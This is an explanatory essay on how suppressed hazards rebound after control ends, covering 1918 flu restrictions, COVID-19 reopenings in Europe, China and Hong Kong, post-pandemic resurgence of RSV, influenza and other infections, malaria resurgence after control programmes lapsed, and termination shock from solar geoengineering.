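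Overall, 46 additional days of restrictions were associated with about 7% more deaths a year. Comparing cities within the same region lowers the figure to about 3%. How quickly a city acted made no significant difference.

Chapelle proposes lost immunity as the mechanism. A person's first encounter with a family of flu strains may shape their defences for life, so people who escaped infection in October 1918 may have been more vulnerable to that virus's descendants. This would be a true overshoot. Several of his checks make a simple error less likely. For instance, longer restrictions were not associated with more suicides, homicides or accidents, and removing any single city barely changed the result.

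However, there is good reason to doubt that the restrictions caused the later deaths, because the number of days a city spent under restrictions was partly a result of its epidemic. Fourteen cities closed their schools twice and Kansas City closed them three times, so a bad November would often add to a city's total. Comparing each city with its own past doesn't remove this problem.

The estimated effect also seems too large for the mechanism. In the regional comparison, each day of restrictions adds 0.011 deaths per 1,000 residents a year. For a city with the average 88 days of restrictions, that is about one death per 1,000 a year, or nearly seven in total from 1918 to 1924. The pandemic itself killed about five per 1,000 in these cities during its worst autumn and winter. It is hard to see how missing one round of infection could cause more deaths than the whole epidemic, especially as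 most of Chapelle's estimates for deaths from influenza and pneumonia alone are not statistically significant.

After 1918, death rates were below their 1911 level in both groups of cities, by about 15% in cities with short restrictions and 9% in cities with long ones. Some other difference between the growing cities of the West and the older cities of the East could explain this gap. Chapelle's monthly results are more convincing because they match the second peaks that other researchers found. They suggest that many of the lives saved in October were lost by the end of the year.

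The 1918 restrictions probably reduced total deaths somewhat, with plausible estimates ranging from almost nothing to about a third. No city had an effective vaccine to wait for, and Lipsitch calls a delay "just delay" if it doesn't allow time for one.

### Europe's second wave in 2020

European governments lifted most of their spring restrictions between May and July 2020. Italy's daily reported cases had peaked at 6,554 in spring, and they reached 40,896 on 13 November.

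That comparison greatly exaggerates the difference, because so few people could get a test in spring. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 incidence and deaths*, a 2024 comparison of 32 European countries, counts 1.6 million cases and 178,369 deaths in the first wave, and 18.5 million cases and 328,426 deaths in the second wave up to the end of December. The second wave had eleven times as many cases as the first but 1.8 times as many deaths, and it hadn't finished when the count ended.

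Lifting the restrictions made this wave possible, but it wasn't the only cause. Infections stayed low for weeks after most countries reopened, partly because infections that double every two weeks take about three months to grow a hundredfold. But the sharp rise in October came almost everywhere at once, even though countries had reopened on different dates and kept different rules. This suggests that colder weather and more time indoors also contributed.

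New variants explain much less of the rebound. The more contagious Alpha variant emerged in England in the autumn and became dominant on the continent only in early 2021, after the November peaks in France and Italy. Another variant did spread across Europe from Spain during the summer, but this seems to have been due more to holiday travel than to any biological advantage.

Governments also continued to impose restrictions in the second wave, but they relied less on closing public spaces and institutions and more on masks and travel limits. Simulations of the second waves in Germany, France and Italy suggest that carrying forward the effective spring measures would have contained those waves better.

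The rebound does not mean the spring lockdowns were worse than doing nothing. A national survey in Spain, one of the worst-hit countries, found antibodies in only about 5% of people after the first wave. With so many people still susceptible, the SIR model predicts a later epidemic almost as large as an uncontrolled one. The two waves together killed about 507,000 people in these countries by the end of 2020, or roughly one in 1,000. An epidemic that infected half the population and killed 0.5% of those infected would have caused about 1.3 million deaths.

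That baseline is a rough calculation, and people would have avoided each other somewhat even without orders. The direction of the effect is still fairly certain, because vaccination began at the end of December 2020. People whose infections were delayed by the restrictions until the following summer could have some protection by then, a benefit that no city had in 1918.

### China's exit from zero-COVID

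China stopped nearly all COVID-19 transmission for most of three years through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. On 7 December 2022, at the start of winter, the government lifted most of these measures with little warning. Very few of China's 1.4 billion people had caught the virus, so their immunity came almost entirely from vaccines.

More than 90% of the population had completed a first course of vaccination, but coverage was lowest among the oldest people, who needed it most. Official figures from late November showed that only about 66% of people over 80 had completed a first course and just 40% had received a booster. Many people had received their last dose more than six months earlier, so they had little protection left against infection, though more against severe disease.

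The wave had already begun when China's zero-COVID policy ended in December 2022. In a 2023 paper in Nature Medicine, Leung, Lau and colleagues used a transmission model to estimate that each case in Beijing was infecting more than three other people by mid-November. They estimated that about 76% of the city had caught the virus by 22 December and 92% by the end of January. The chief epidemiologist of China's disease control agency said in late January that about 80% of people nationwide had been infected. That figure is less certain because mass testing had stopped, but every serious estimate implies that most of the country caught the virus within about two months.

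Estimates of the number of deaths differ far more:

- Chinese authorities reported about 60,000 COVID-related deaths between 8 December and 12 January. They counted only deaths in hospitals, so this is a minimum.
- Du and colleagues, writing in Emerging Infectious Diseases in 2023, used an epidemic model and estimated 1.41 million deaths between December and February.
- Xiao, Wang and colleagues, in JAMA Network Open in the same year, estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January, with a range of 0.71 to 4.43 million. They compared obituaries of staff and retired staff at three universities with earlier years, then used internet searches for terms such as crematoriums to extend the result to other regions.

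The obituary method starts from actual deaths, but university staff aren't typical of China, and search activity is an indirect guide to mortality elsewhere. The model avoids these problems but depends on an assumption about how deadly the infection was. The two methods are very different, so it is encouraging that their central estimates are similar, at 1.0 to 1.3 deaths per 1,000 people. The official count is much too low to be a plausible total.

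This was clearly worse than the calm before it, but probably much better than if China had never slowed the virus. If the original virus had spread through two-thirds of China in 2020, before vaccines existed, and killed 0.5% of those infected, about 4.7 million people would have died, which is more than the upper end of the obituary estimate. The United States, which slowed the virus much less, had recorded more than three COVID deaths per 1,000 people by the end of 2022.

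It is fairer to criticize China for wasting some of the time it gained. The government had nearly two years to vaccinate people over 80 and could have reopened in a better season. It could therefore probably have avoided many of the deaths by handling the reopening better, but not by letting the virus spread in 2020.

### Hong Kong and the countries that vaccinated first

Hong Kong's outbreak had already shown how deadly COVID could be where many old people were unvaccinated. The city recorded only 213 COVID deaths before 2022. The Omicron variant then got past its border controls, and about 9,000 people, or 1.2 per 1,000 residents, had died by May. Most residents over 80 had not received two doses of a vaccine when the wave began.

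Hong Kong tightened its restrictions as the wave grew, but they could no longer contain such a contagious variant. A rebound can therefore happen when a measure stops working, even if it is still in place, so a government can't count on choosing the date. Even so, Hong Kong's cumulative COVID-19 death rate remained less than half that of the United States.

Singapore, Australia and New Zealand also held infections down for long periods, but they reopened after vaccinating most adults, including nearly all old people in Australia and New Zealand. Singapore began to relax restrictions in the second half of 2021. Australia had tied reopening to vaccination targets and followed late that year, and New Zealand reopened its borders in stages during 2022. All three then had far more infections than they had before reopening.

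Cumulative excess mortality from 2020 onwards is a better test of the restrictions than excess mortality after reopening alone, because it also accounts for the deaths they prevented. Australia's Actuaries Institute estimated about 20,000 excess deaths in 2022, roughly 12% more than expected. But Australian deaths were below normal in 2020, when influenza and most other respiratory infections almost vanished. Some frail people who would have died that year probably died in 2022 instead, which lowered the 2020 figure and raised the 2022 one.

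From 2020 to 2023, Australia had around one excess death per 1,000 people. Singapore's health ministry counted about 2,500 excess deaths up to June 2022, or just under 0.5 per 1,000 people. New Zealand's cumulative excess mortality was close to zero because the lives saved in the first two years roughly offset later excess deaths.

These totals depend on estimates of how many people would have died without a pandemic. New Zealand's closed borders slowed its population growth, for example, so a method that extends the earlier trend in deaths can get that estimate wrong. The three countries were also rich, and two are remote islands that could close their borders unusually well, so we can't tell from them how a poorer or less isolated country would have fared with the same policy.

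New Zealand and Hong Kong both kept almost everyone uninfected for two years, until Omicron broke through in early 2022. By the end of that year, New Zealand's COVID death rate was less than half of Hong Kong's. The most likely reason is that New Zealand had vaccinated nearly all its old people before the virus reached them. Geography can't explain a difference that arose after Omicron had broken through in both places.

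## Infections that returned after years of suppression

COVID-19 restrictions also suppressed infections that nobody was targeting. Baker, Saad-Roy and colleagues noted in *Long-term benefits of nonpharmaceutical interventions for endemic infections* (2022) that American laboratories found 2,857 positive influenza samples in the 2020–21 season, compared with 229,551 two years earlier. Australia confirmed 598 influenza cases in 2021, down from 313,000 in 2019. Almost nobody was immune to the COVID-19 virus when it arrived, but many people had some protection against these older infections, which had been circulating for generations. That protection needs constant renewal, so it declined while the infections were rare.

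### How immunity runs down

Births gradually refill the pool of susceptible people and are the main source of new hosts for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways that can put babies in hospital. Most children catch RSV by the age of two. Baker and colleagues estimate that its R0 in Texas is about 7, so when it circulates steadily, about one person in seven (14%) is susceptible. Births add a little over 1% of the population each year, so a year without RSV raises the susceptible share to about 15%. The additional people are nearly all babies and toddlers, so when the virus returns, it can infect two years' worth of children at once.

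Waning immunity can increase the number of susceptible people much faster. Influenza evolves to evade immunity. The same 2022 study models it with an R0 of 1.8 and protection that lasts 40 weeks on average. Under those assumptions, about 56% of people are susceptible in normal times, and a year without any influenza would raise that to 88%. The real increase was probably smaller, because a virus that infects fewer people has fewer chances to evolve.

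This stored hazard can bring an epidemic back even if the measure stays in place. Baker and colleagues simulated a permanent 20% cut in transmission, which routine mask wearing might produce. RSV stayed rare for three or four years and then returned in outbreaks about as large as before. Influenza returned after one or two years, with lower peaks.

The difference comes from R0. In the simplest version of these models, the long-run number of infections is proportional to 1 − 1/R0. Lowering R0 by 20% reduces that number by only 4% if R0 starts at 7, but by 31% if it starts at 1.8. In both cases more people end up susceptible, so lifting the measure later can still cause a spike. A vaccine that prevents infection avoids this problem. When the simulated restrictions lasted three years and 80% of newborns were vaccinated from then on, RSV infections were permanently lower.

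### RSV and influenza after the restrictions

In June 2020, about three months into the American restrictions, Baker, Park and colleagues (2020) forecast the rebound in *The impact of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions on the future dynamics*. They fitted a model to past RSV cases in more than 300 US counties and Mexican states, then simulated a 20% cut in transmission lasting six months or a year. Large outbreaks followed in the simulations, with the peak most likely in the winter of 2021–22. Longer restrictions usually led to larger outbreaks, but in New York a full year of restrictions led to a longer, less intense epidemic than six months did. The influenza forecast was much less certain because it depended on which strains would be circulating.

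RSV came back strongly, often in the wrong season. Jackson, Wijlaars and colleagues (2026) report in *Paediatric infection hospital admissions in England* that bronchiolitis admissions among children under five were 5.7 times their usual level in July to September 2021. The ratio is high partly because bronchiolitis is normally rare in summer. Monthly admissions never reached their pre-pandemic winter peaks, and by the last quarter of the year admissions for all respiratory infections were 10% below normal. England's summer wave therefore looks more like a mistimed winter wave than an unusually large epidemic.

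Other countries had a larger wave a year later. *Hospitalisations for respiratory tract infections in preterm and term born children*, a Norwegian study by Asheim, Risnes and colleagues (2026), summarises Canadian data in which RSV admissions were about normal in 2021–22, twice the usual number in 2022–23 and close to normal the year after. The 2022–23 season was also large and early in much of the northern hemisphere. The 2020 forecast correctly predicted a rebound but, in many places, put its peak about a year too early. One likely reason is that restrictions lasted longer than the one year assumed in the model and ended gradually.

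The children hospitalized with RSV were also older. At a children's hospital in Florence, the share of RSV patients over one year old rose from 21.5% to 39.5%, according to *Epidemiology of respiratory syncytial virus in hospitalized children over a 9-year period*. Suss and Simões (2024), in *Respiratory Syncytial Virus Hospital-Based Burden of Disease in Children*, found that American RSV admissions in 2021 and 2022 rose in every age group under five, and most among children aged two and over. However, admissions with a diagnosis of bronchiolitis did not rise, which suggests that the increase in RSV admissions was partly due to hospitals testing more children for the virus.

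*Burden of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) hospitalizations among adults* reports that RSV admissions per 100,000 Brazilians aged 60 and over rose from 0.95 in 2019 to 2.07 in 2021 and 3.69 in 2024. More testing probably also explains much of this rise. A backlog of susceptible people is a poor explanation for an increase that continues for years, because the backlog should shrink once the virus returns.

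*Immunity Debt for Seasonal Influenza After the COVID‐19 Pandemic* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides the widest comparison for influenza, using reports from 116 countries. Winter cases fell by 46% during the restrictions and were 132% above the expected level (uncertainty range 35% to 256%) in the first winter after they ended. However, these reports depend on how many people get tested. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with patient records from six European countries, they found no winter increase, although four of the countries had more cases than expected in summer.

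### Mycoplasma and group A streptococcus

*Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a bacterium that often causes pneumonia in school-age children, took much longer to return. *The Post-Pandemic Return of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* reports that 8.6% of tests worldwide detected it before the pandemic, under 2% in each of the next three years, and 11.5% between April 2023 and March 2024. By then, most countries had been without restrictions for over a year. Mycoplasma normally causes large epidemics only every three to seven years and spreads slowly from person to person, which may explain part of the delay.

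A hospital system in Ohio recorded more than 2,000 cases of *Mycoplasma pneumoniae* infection in four months of 2024, compared with 1,350 in the seven years from 2012 to the start of 2019. But *Macrolide-Resistant Mycoplasma pneumoniae Infections among Children after COVID-19 Pandemic, Ohio, USA* also reports that a smaller share of the infected children needed hospital care than before the pandemic, possibly because doctors were testing more children with mild illness. *Post-pandemic surge of Mycoplasma pneumoniae in Ontario, 2024* (McTaggart, Eshaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports many more infections but no increase in severity.

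Group A streptococcus usually causes sore throats and scarlet fever, but it can kill when it invades the blood or lungs. These invasive infections became rarer during the pandemic, then surged in several European countries in late 2022, mainly among children under ten. England's surge came around December, months before the usual spring peak.

Lost immunity is only one possible reason for the rebound. The Swedish researchers Mellström Dahlgren, Li and colleagues think more virulent strains probably drove the increase (*Post-pandemic respiratory infections in children born during or before the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2026). Viral infections also make it easier for bacteria to invade the lungs, and Asheim and colleagues cite a large European analysis that linked streptococcal pneumonia to waves of RSV and influenza. The viral rebound could therefore have caused part of the streptococcal surge.

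### The dispute over immunity debt

In 2021 a group of French paediatricians popularised the term "immunity debt" for the expected consequences of low exposure to germs. People now use it for two claims. The population claim is that more people than usual were susceptible when the restrictions ended because they had missed their usual infections. The individual claim is that a lack of germs weakened people's immune systems in general, so that they became more seriously ill than people with equally little past exposure would have before the pandemic. Some descriptions blur the two. *Respiratory pathogenic microbial infections*, for example, compares the immune system after the restrictions to "a blank sheet of paper".

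There is good evidence that suppressing infections left populations with less immunity. As this explanation predicts, RSV patients were older, waves came out of season and a quieter period followed a large wave. According to *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2022–24*, England had a summer surge of RSV, then a winter with less RSV than expected. *Post-pandemic resurgence and collapse of Mycoplasma pneumoniae in hospitalized children* describes a similar sequence in China. In other studies, blood tests showed that preschool children had fewer antibodies against RSV and influenza than in earlier years.

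The population claim also predicts larger rebounds where restrictions were stricter, but the evidence for this is weaker. Chen and colleagues found this relationship for influenza, but strictness explained only 14–17% of the variation between countries. Sweden kept its preschools open throughout the pandemic and still had a large rebound.

Critics point to other causes, such as more social contact after the restrictions, more testing and changes in the germs. *Clonal replacement by a P1-1/ST3 lineage in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae* documents one lineage of Mycoplasma displacing others in the Chinese city of Jinan between 2021 and 2024. These explanations are compatible with immunity debt and probably account for part of the increase. Some critics instead argue that COVID-19 infections damaged people's immune systems. That can't be the whole explanation, because Western Australia had a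 large out-of-season RSV wave in late 2020, when almost nobody there had caught COVID-19.

The individual claim has much less support. Its best evidence comes from Sweden, where children born in 2020 had 2.5 times the odds of going to hospital with a lower respiratory infection between the ages of two and four as children born in 2015. But the same difference would be expected if many children had their first infections two years late. Mellström Dahlgren and colleagues found the same pattern in households of three or fewer people, where children should meet fewer germs at home, and took this as a sign that immunity mattered more than exposure. This seems a weak test, since most Swedish children of that age attend preschool and can catch infections there.

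### Did the extra cases exceed those avoided?

The Swedish data are unusually useful here because they cover each child's first four years. The table shows how many children per 100,000 went to hospital at least once with each condition. The children born in 2015 turned four before the pandemic, so they are a rough baseline without the slowdown.

| Condition | Under 2, born 2015 | Under 2, born 2020 | Ages 2–4, born 2015 | Ages 2–4, born 2020 | All four years, born 2015 | All four years, born 2020 |
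|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower respiratory infection | 2,337 | 1,258 | 557 | 1,323 | 2,771 | 2,467 |
| RSV | 1,009 | 536 | 137 | 553 | 1,134 | 1,070 |
| Pneumonia | 766 | 598 | 437 | 900 | 1,160 | 1,451 |
| Influenza | 155 | 42 | 104 | 300 | 257 | 341 |
| Mycoplasma | 105 | 67 | 26 | 98 | 130 | 165 |
| Pus around the lungs | 2 | 15 | 6 | 31 | 8 | 43 |

The number of later RSV admissions almost exactly matched the number avoided, but the delay still had some value because RSV is most dangerous in the first months of life. Total lower respiratory infections ended 11% below the baseline, although this category excludes COVID-19.

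Influenza and pneumonia ended about 33% and 25% above their levels in the earlier birth cohort. Pus around the lungs, a serious complication of bacterial pneumonia, was about five times as common, but the increase was from 8 children to 40, and the more virulent streptococci may have caused many of those cases. A single earlier birth cohort is also an unreliable baseline. Children born in 2018 had more Mycoplasma admissions over their first four years than those born in 2020, even though the 2018 group spent much of their third and fourth years under restrictions.

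In Norway, Asheim and colleagues compared hospital admissions for all respiratory infections among children aged one to five with a forecast from pre-pandemic data. By December 2022, children born at term had had about 370 fewer admissions than expected, while the total for those born prematurely was about as expected. The data end during a large winter wave, so the reduction may have shrunk further. A similar French analysis still found a net reduction by March 2023.

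In Poland, the RSV rebound may have added only slightly more hospital admissions than restrictions avoided, but the estimate depends on how many admissions there would have been without them. *Epidemiology of Respiratory Syncytial Virus Hospitalizations in Poland* reports 10,418 RSV admissions of young children in 2019–20, only 259 the next season and roughly 20,000 in each of the following two. If admissions would otherwise have stayed at 10,418 a season, restrictions avoided about 10,000 and the rebound added about 19,000. But admissions had doubled in the four years before the pandemic. If they had kept rising by the same number each year, restrictions would have avoided about 11,500 and the rebound would have added about 12,700.

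The rebound probably cancelled most of the restrictions' incidental benefit for children, and may have outweighed it for influenza and some bacterial infections. This harm is a small part of the restrictions' overall balance of harms and benefits, since their purpose was to prevent deaths from COVID-19.

### Malaria when control stops

Malaria is an example that spans decades. Mosquitoes carry the parasite between people, and spraying insecticide inside houses can suppress it almost completely without removing the conditions that allow it to spread. People in heavily affected areas acquire partial immunity through repeated infections, first against severe disease and later against milder attacks. They cannot build up this immunity while control is working.

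Sri Lanka had 2.8 million malaria cases in 1946 and 17 in 1963, of which 11 came from abroad. The government stopped spraying in 1964, following international guidance for places where transmission seemed to have ended. Surveillance weakened, and people moved around the country for mining and farming. By 1969, annual cases had risen to 538,000, about a fifth of the 1946 figure. Even so, the country had avoided many millions of cases in between.

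In *Malaria resurgence*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012) reviewed 75 resurgences of malaria in 61 countries from the 1930s to the 2000s. They use "resurgence" for a return towards the old level and "rebound" for a hypothetical overshoot in a population that has lost its immunity. In many of their examples, malaria returned to its old level. A trial in Garki, Nigeria, reduced the share of people with parasites from around 50% to below 5%, but the share returned to around 50% after the trial ended. On the border between Kenya and Tanzania, malaria took three years to return to its old level.

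Observers at least partly blamed weakened control programmes for 68 of the 75 resurgences (91%). More than half of these involved a shortage of money, 32 involved complacency or poor execution, and 17 followed a deliberate decision to stop control. Observers also blamed conditions that favoured transmission, such as migration or new irrigation, for 44 resurgences, and resistance to drugs or insecticides for 24.

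Success often led to cuts in malaria control. In Thailand, foreign donors phased out their support after the share of blood samples with parasites fell to 1.7%, and within six years the share had risen to 8%. In western Kenya, three rounds of spraying almost eliminated malaria, but continuing would have cost as much as the district's entire health budget, so the local government stopped. Cases soon rose sharply.

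These counts show what people believed caused the resurgences, not firmly established causes. Only 45 of the 273 causal claims came with detailed evidence, although weakened programmes were also the most common explanation among those 45. Because the review includes only places where malaria returned, it can't be used to estimate how often stopping control leads to a resurgence. Cohen and colleagues note that only four of the 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria appear among their cases.

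### When preventive treatment ends

Trials of drugs that prevent malaria give a clearer test of overshoot because they include untreated children. Young children take the drugs for a limited time and afterwards have less natural immunity than others of their age. Greenwood, Zongo and colleagues (2022) call the resulting cases "delayed malaria" in *Resurgent and delayed malaria*.

In the year after one season of treatment, treated children had 12% more malaria than untreated children in Burkina Faso and 9% more in Mali, though the difference in Mali could be due to chance. A Gambian trial, which treated some children for up to five years, also found an increase. In all three countries, treatment prevented far more cases than the later increase added.

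The least favourable result comes from Tanzania, where infants took a preventive drug every week for a year. By the age of four, they had had slightly more attacks of uncomplicated malaria in total than untreated children, but fewer severe attacks. Other trials found no rebound. Ugandan children who took a drug every four weeks until the age of two had less malaria in the following year than children who took it every twelve weeks.

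Greenwood and colleagues suspect that the risk of rebound is greatest when strong protection stops abruptly. Bed nets lose their insecticide gradually, which may let children have a few mild infections while they still have some protection. Vaccine protection also fades slowly, but this may not remove the risk entirely. At one site in Burkina Faso, children who received the RTS,S malaria vaccine later had more cases of uncomplicated malaria than unvaccinated children, but not more cases of severe malaria.

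### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

The United States was one of the largest funders of malaria control when it cut its foreign aid in early 2025. *African leaders and regional institutions* reports that the government immediately ended 86% of the programmes at its development agency, USAID. Its proposed budget for 2026 would also have cut the President's Malaria Initiative, the main American malaria programme, by 45% and given nothing to the Global Fund, an international health fund that got a third of its budget from the United States.

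*Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* cites an estimate that American aid prevents about 293,000 malaria deaths a year. It also projects more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, a widely quoted figure that covers all causes, including HIV and tuberculosis. Both numbers come from models of what the aid achieved, and the actual toll will depend on how much of the money other governments replace.

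Researchers have so far documented the damage to malaria programmes better than any resulting rise in cases. In April 2026, *Prioritising in a crisis* described staff shortages, broken supply chains and weaker surveillance. The lack of a clear increase by then is not very reassuring, because several past resurgences took years to develop and health services that test fewer people will be slower to notice one.

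## Masked warming: what happens if solar geoengineering stops

Solar geoengineering, like malaria control, would have to be kept up without a break. In stratospheric aerosol injection, the most studied version, jets would release reflective particles, or gases that form them, about 20 km up. Most of the particles would fall out within a year or two, but much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries or longer. The masked warming would therefore grow with each year of emissions, and the operators would have to keep adding more particles to hold the temperature steady.

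*Termination shock* is the usual name for the rapid warming that would follow if a large programme stopped suddenly. Nobody has injected enough particles to affect the climate, so the evidence comes mainly from models.

### How fast the hidden warming would return

Suppose carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year for 50 years while geoengineering cancels its warming. The concentration ends up 64% higher, which has 0.72 times the heating effect of a doubling. A doubling traps about 3.7 extra watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, so the masked forcing (the extra heating that geoengineering cancels) is about 2.7 watts per square metre. If a doubling eventually warms the planet by 3°C, the masked warming is about 2.2°C.

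This warming would take time to appear, mainly because the oceans warm slowly. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) cites simulations in which about a quarter of the eventual warming follows within a year of a sudden change in forcing, half within ten years and three quarters within a century. About 1.1°C of the 2.2°C would therefore appear in the first decade, and new emissions during that decade would add a little more. Without geoengineering, the same rise in carbon dioxide warms the planet by slightly under 0.3°C per decade, so warming after a stop would be roughly four times as fast.

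In *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (2013), Jones, Haywood and colleagues ran this scenario in 11 climate models, dimming the sun as a simple substitute for particles. After 50 years, the geoengineered world was on average 1.2°C cooler than the baseline. In the decade after full sunlight returned, the planet warmed 4.1 times as fast as in the baseline, with individual models ranging from 2.4 to 7.0 times.

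Scientific American's *Starting, Then Stopping Geoengineering Could Dangerously Accelerate Climate Change* summarises the result as 50 years of averted change returning within five to ten years. That is slightly too fast for temperature, since the rate Jones and colleagues report implies that about 55% of the gap closes in five years and 80% in ten. Particles would also fade more gradually than a dimmed sun could brighten, but in the one model that allowed a comparison, this slowed the warming only modestly.

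In the terms used for other hazards, the catch-up is almost complete. During the second decade after stopping, simulated temperatures were still about 0.2°C below the baseline on average across the models, because the oceans had absorbed less heat during geoengineering. Ordinary warming would take about six years to close that gap, so the remaining delay is around 12% of the 50 years, and it would probably keep shrinking.

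### Emissions and duration set the size of the rebound

A shorter programme could still leave a large rebound if emissions were high. McCusker (2014), in *Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management*, simulated a programme that starts in 2035 and stops in 2060 under very high emissions. The particles first return the temperature to its late 20th-century level, so they hide a lot of warming from the start. After they disappear, the planet warms by 1.16°C per decade for 20 years, about six times the observed rate since 1975.

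McCusker's team then ran a simpler model with different emissions, programme lengths and values for the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. The ranges in the table come from varying that sensitivity.

| Emissions | Length of programme | Sudden jump in forcing (watts per square metre) | Warming per decade over the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 20 years | About 1 | 0.2–0.6°C |
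| Very high | 80 years | Over 5 | 0.6–2°C |
| Low | 20 to 80 years | Under about 2 | Below about 0.4°C |

If emissions are low, the rebound stays fairly small however long the programme lasts, because little extra carbon dioxide builds up while it runs. But geoengineering would be most useful if emissions were high and the climate very sensitive, and those conditions also produce the worst rebound.

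### The same temperature, much sooner

Kelly McCusker told the University of Washington, in *Embarking on geoengineering then stopping would speed up global warming* (2014), that the final temperature would be "roughly the same as what it would have been", but that ecosystems would have very little time to adapt. Stopping would clearly make warming faster than if it had never been slowed, but the final temperature would be no higher unless the cooler decades had weakened efforts to cut emissions, as in Hartzmark and Shue's economic model.

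Ecologists often express the rate of warming as climate velocity, which *Speed of environmental change frames relative ecological risk* (2024) describes as the speed and direction in which an organism must move to stay at its starting temperature. *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026), an explainer from the sunlight-reflection website SRM360, cites a study in which species must move almost three times as fast, on average, after sudden termination as under moderate warming. Many mammals may already be too slow to keep up with ordinary climate change.

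Farmers would also have less time to adapt. Ten years after termination in the Jones scenario, the climate would be close to the baseline, but farmers would have had ten years to change their crops instead of sixty. In McCusker's simulation, nearly half of the land area that warmed over 20 years also became drier. Bad harvests could then hit many regions at once, leaving fewer places with a surplus to sell.

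The evidence is much weaker for rainfall and plant growth than for temperature. Jones and colleagues found that their models differed on where rainfall would change. Of the ten models that simulated plant growth, five showed no significant change in its trend after termination, four showed a slowdown and one showed an acceleration.

A sudden start could damage ecosystems too. *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone*, a review by a United Nations panel, warns that organisms might be unable to adapt to rapid change at the start or end of a programme.

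According to SRM360, it is still unclear how much the speed of warming adds to the harm from the warming itself. The answer matters a great deal for whether termination could make geoengineering worse than doing nothing, because people in the Jones scenario would also have had 50 cooler years. Those years are a large benefit that the rebound doesn't undo if the damage depends mostly on temperature, but a single decade of rapid warming could outweigh them if it depends mostly on speed.

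### How long an interruption can last

A brief stop would do little harm. Parker and Irvine calculate that 92% of the particles would still be in the air after a month, and more than half after eight months.

Farley, MacMartin and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection*, simulated a permanent stop, a ten-year phase-out and interruptions of one and two years. They used the results to build an emulator, a fast substitute for a full climate model, to estimate the effects of other interruptions. According to SRM360, a one-year interruption of a large programme reduced the cooling by about 20%, and the lost cooling returned quickly once injections resumed.

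Reflective's *Physical Impacts of Deployment Interruption* applies the emulator to a smaller programme that has cooled the planet by 0.5°C after ten years. Two years after the injections stop, about 0.2°C of that cooling is gone. This warming is smaller than the cooling caused by the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which was about 0.4°C in two years.

A larger programme would leave less room for error. If one masking 2°C of warming also lost 40% of its cooling in two years, temperatures would rise by 0.8°C in that time. The actual share lost would depend on the programme's size and how long it had been running, but a limit of one year seems more sensible than two.

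Pinatubo is also the nearest thing to a natural test of termination. *Major volcanic eruptions episodically disrupted the continuity of polar warming* describes warming returning rapidly once the eruption's particles had cleared. But the eruption masked the warming from only a few years of emissions, so it can't show how the climate would respond after decades of masking.

### Would anyone let it stop?

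Parker and Irvine argue that termination shock is much less likely than most earlier researchers assumed. They say it would happen only if a programme masking more than a few tenths of a degree of warming stopped suddenly and stayed off for many months. Operators could avoid the shock by phasing the programme out slowly.

To end a solar geoengineering programme, terrorists would have to disable most of a fleet of hundreds of aircraft, probably spread over many airfields, and the operators would have months to bring in spares. An economic collapse would have to be enormous to stop one. On the highest cost estimates then available, a large programme needed $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run. World output would have to fall by more than 90% before $50 billion exceeded 1% of the remaining output of the 20 largest economies. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's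 output by 21%.

A government could also choose to stop injecting particles, but if several countries were able to inject them, it could not end the programme without forcing the others to stop too. Parker and Irvine expect most opponents of the programme to prefer a gradual end. They compare these opponents to people who fought the construction of a nuclear power plant but would not want anyone to close it by causing a meltdown.

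This is convincing about terrorists and local disasters. The cost argument is weaker, because it shows only that countries could afford to continue, not that they would. Malaria control was also affordable for the world, yet it lapsed repeatedly through complacency and lack of money. The incentive to continue would be stronger with geoengineering, since the countries paying for the particles would soon suffer from the warming themselves. Still, rich countries sometimes neglect obvious precautions, and Parker and Irvine give the flood defences of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

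Critics are less confident that governments would stay in control. Alan Robock, a climate scientist who worked on the Jones comparison, told Scientific American that a gradual wind-down assumes "it would all be done rationally". *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* (2025) lists war, pandemics and terrorism as ways people could lose control of the injections. SRM360 adds that a dispute over geoengineering could itself lead to a war in which the air bases might become targets. It considers the risk of termination manageable overall, but warns that programmes run without international cooperation could be much less stable.

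Parker and Irvine accept that a nuclear war or an unprecedented pandemic could end the injections, and that rapid warming would then make the catastrophe worse. They respond that farming and healthcare would also break down, which is true, but the survivors would still have to deal with the extra warming.

They acknowledge that their main safeguard has a drawback. If many countries can keep the programme going, a poor country that suffers droughts because of it may have no way to make those countries stop.

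The length of the commitment seems a more serious problem than any single threat. A 0.5% chance of permanent termination each year, as Hartzmark and Shue assumed, amounts to about a 39% chance over a century. McCusker's team point out that the programme might have to continue for millennia if emissions stayed high. Over that time, termination could become likely even if it were very unlikely in any given year, unless somebody removes the carbon dioxide first.

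### The 2020 cut in ship-fuel sulphur

For decades, ships accidentally carried out a weak form of geoengineering by burning high-sulphur fuel, which produces particles that brighten clouds over the ocean. On 1 January 2020, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, lowered the sulphur limit for fuel from 3.5% to 0.5% to protect human health. Ships' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about 80%. Because particles this low in the atmosphere last only days, much of the masking ended almost at once.

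After record heat in 2023, some researchers called the change a termination shock and calculated that it could more than double the rate of warming in the 2020s. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre objected that the calculation probably counted some of the warming twice, because it started from observed 2020 temperatures, which already included part of the effect.

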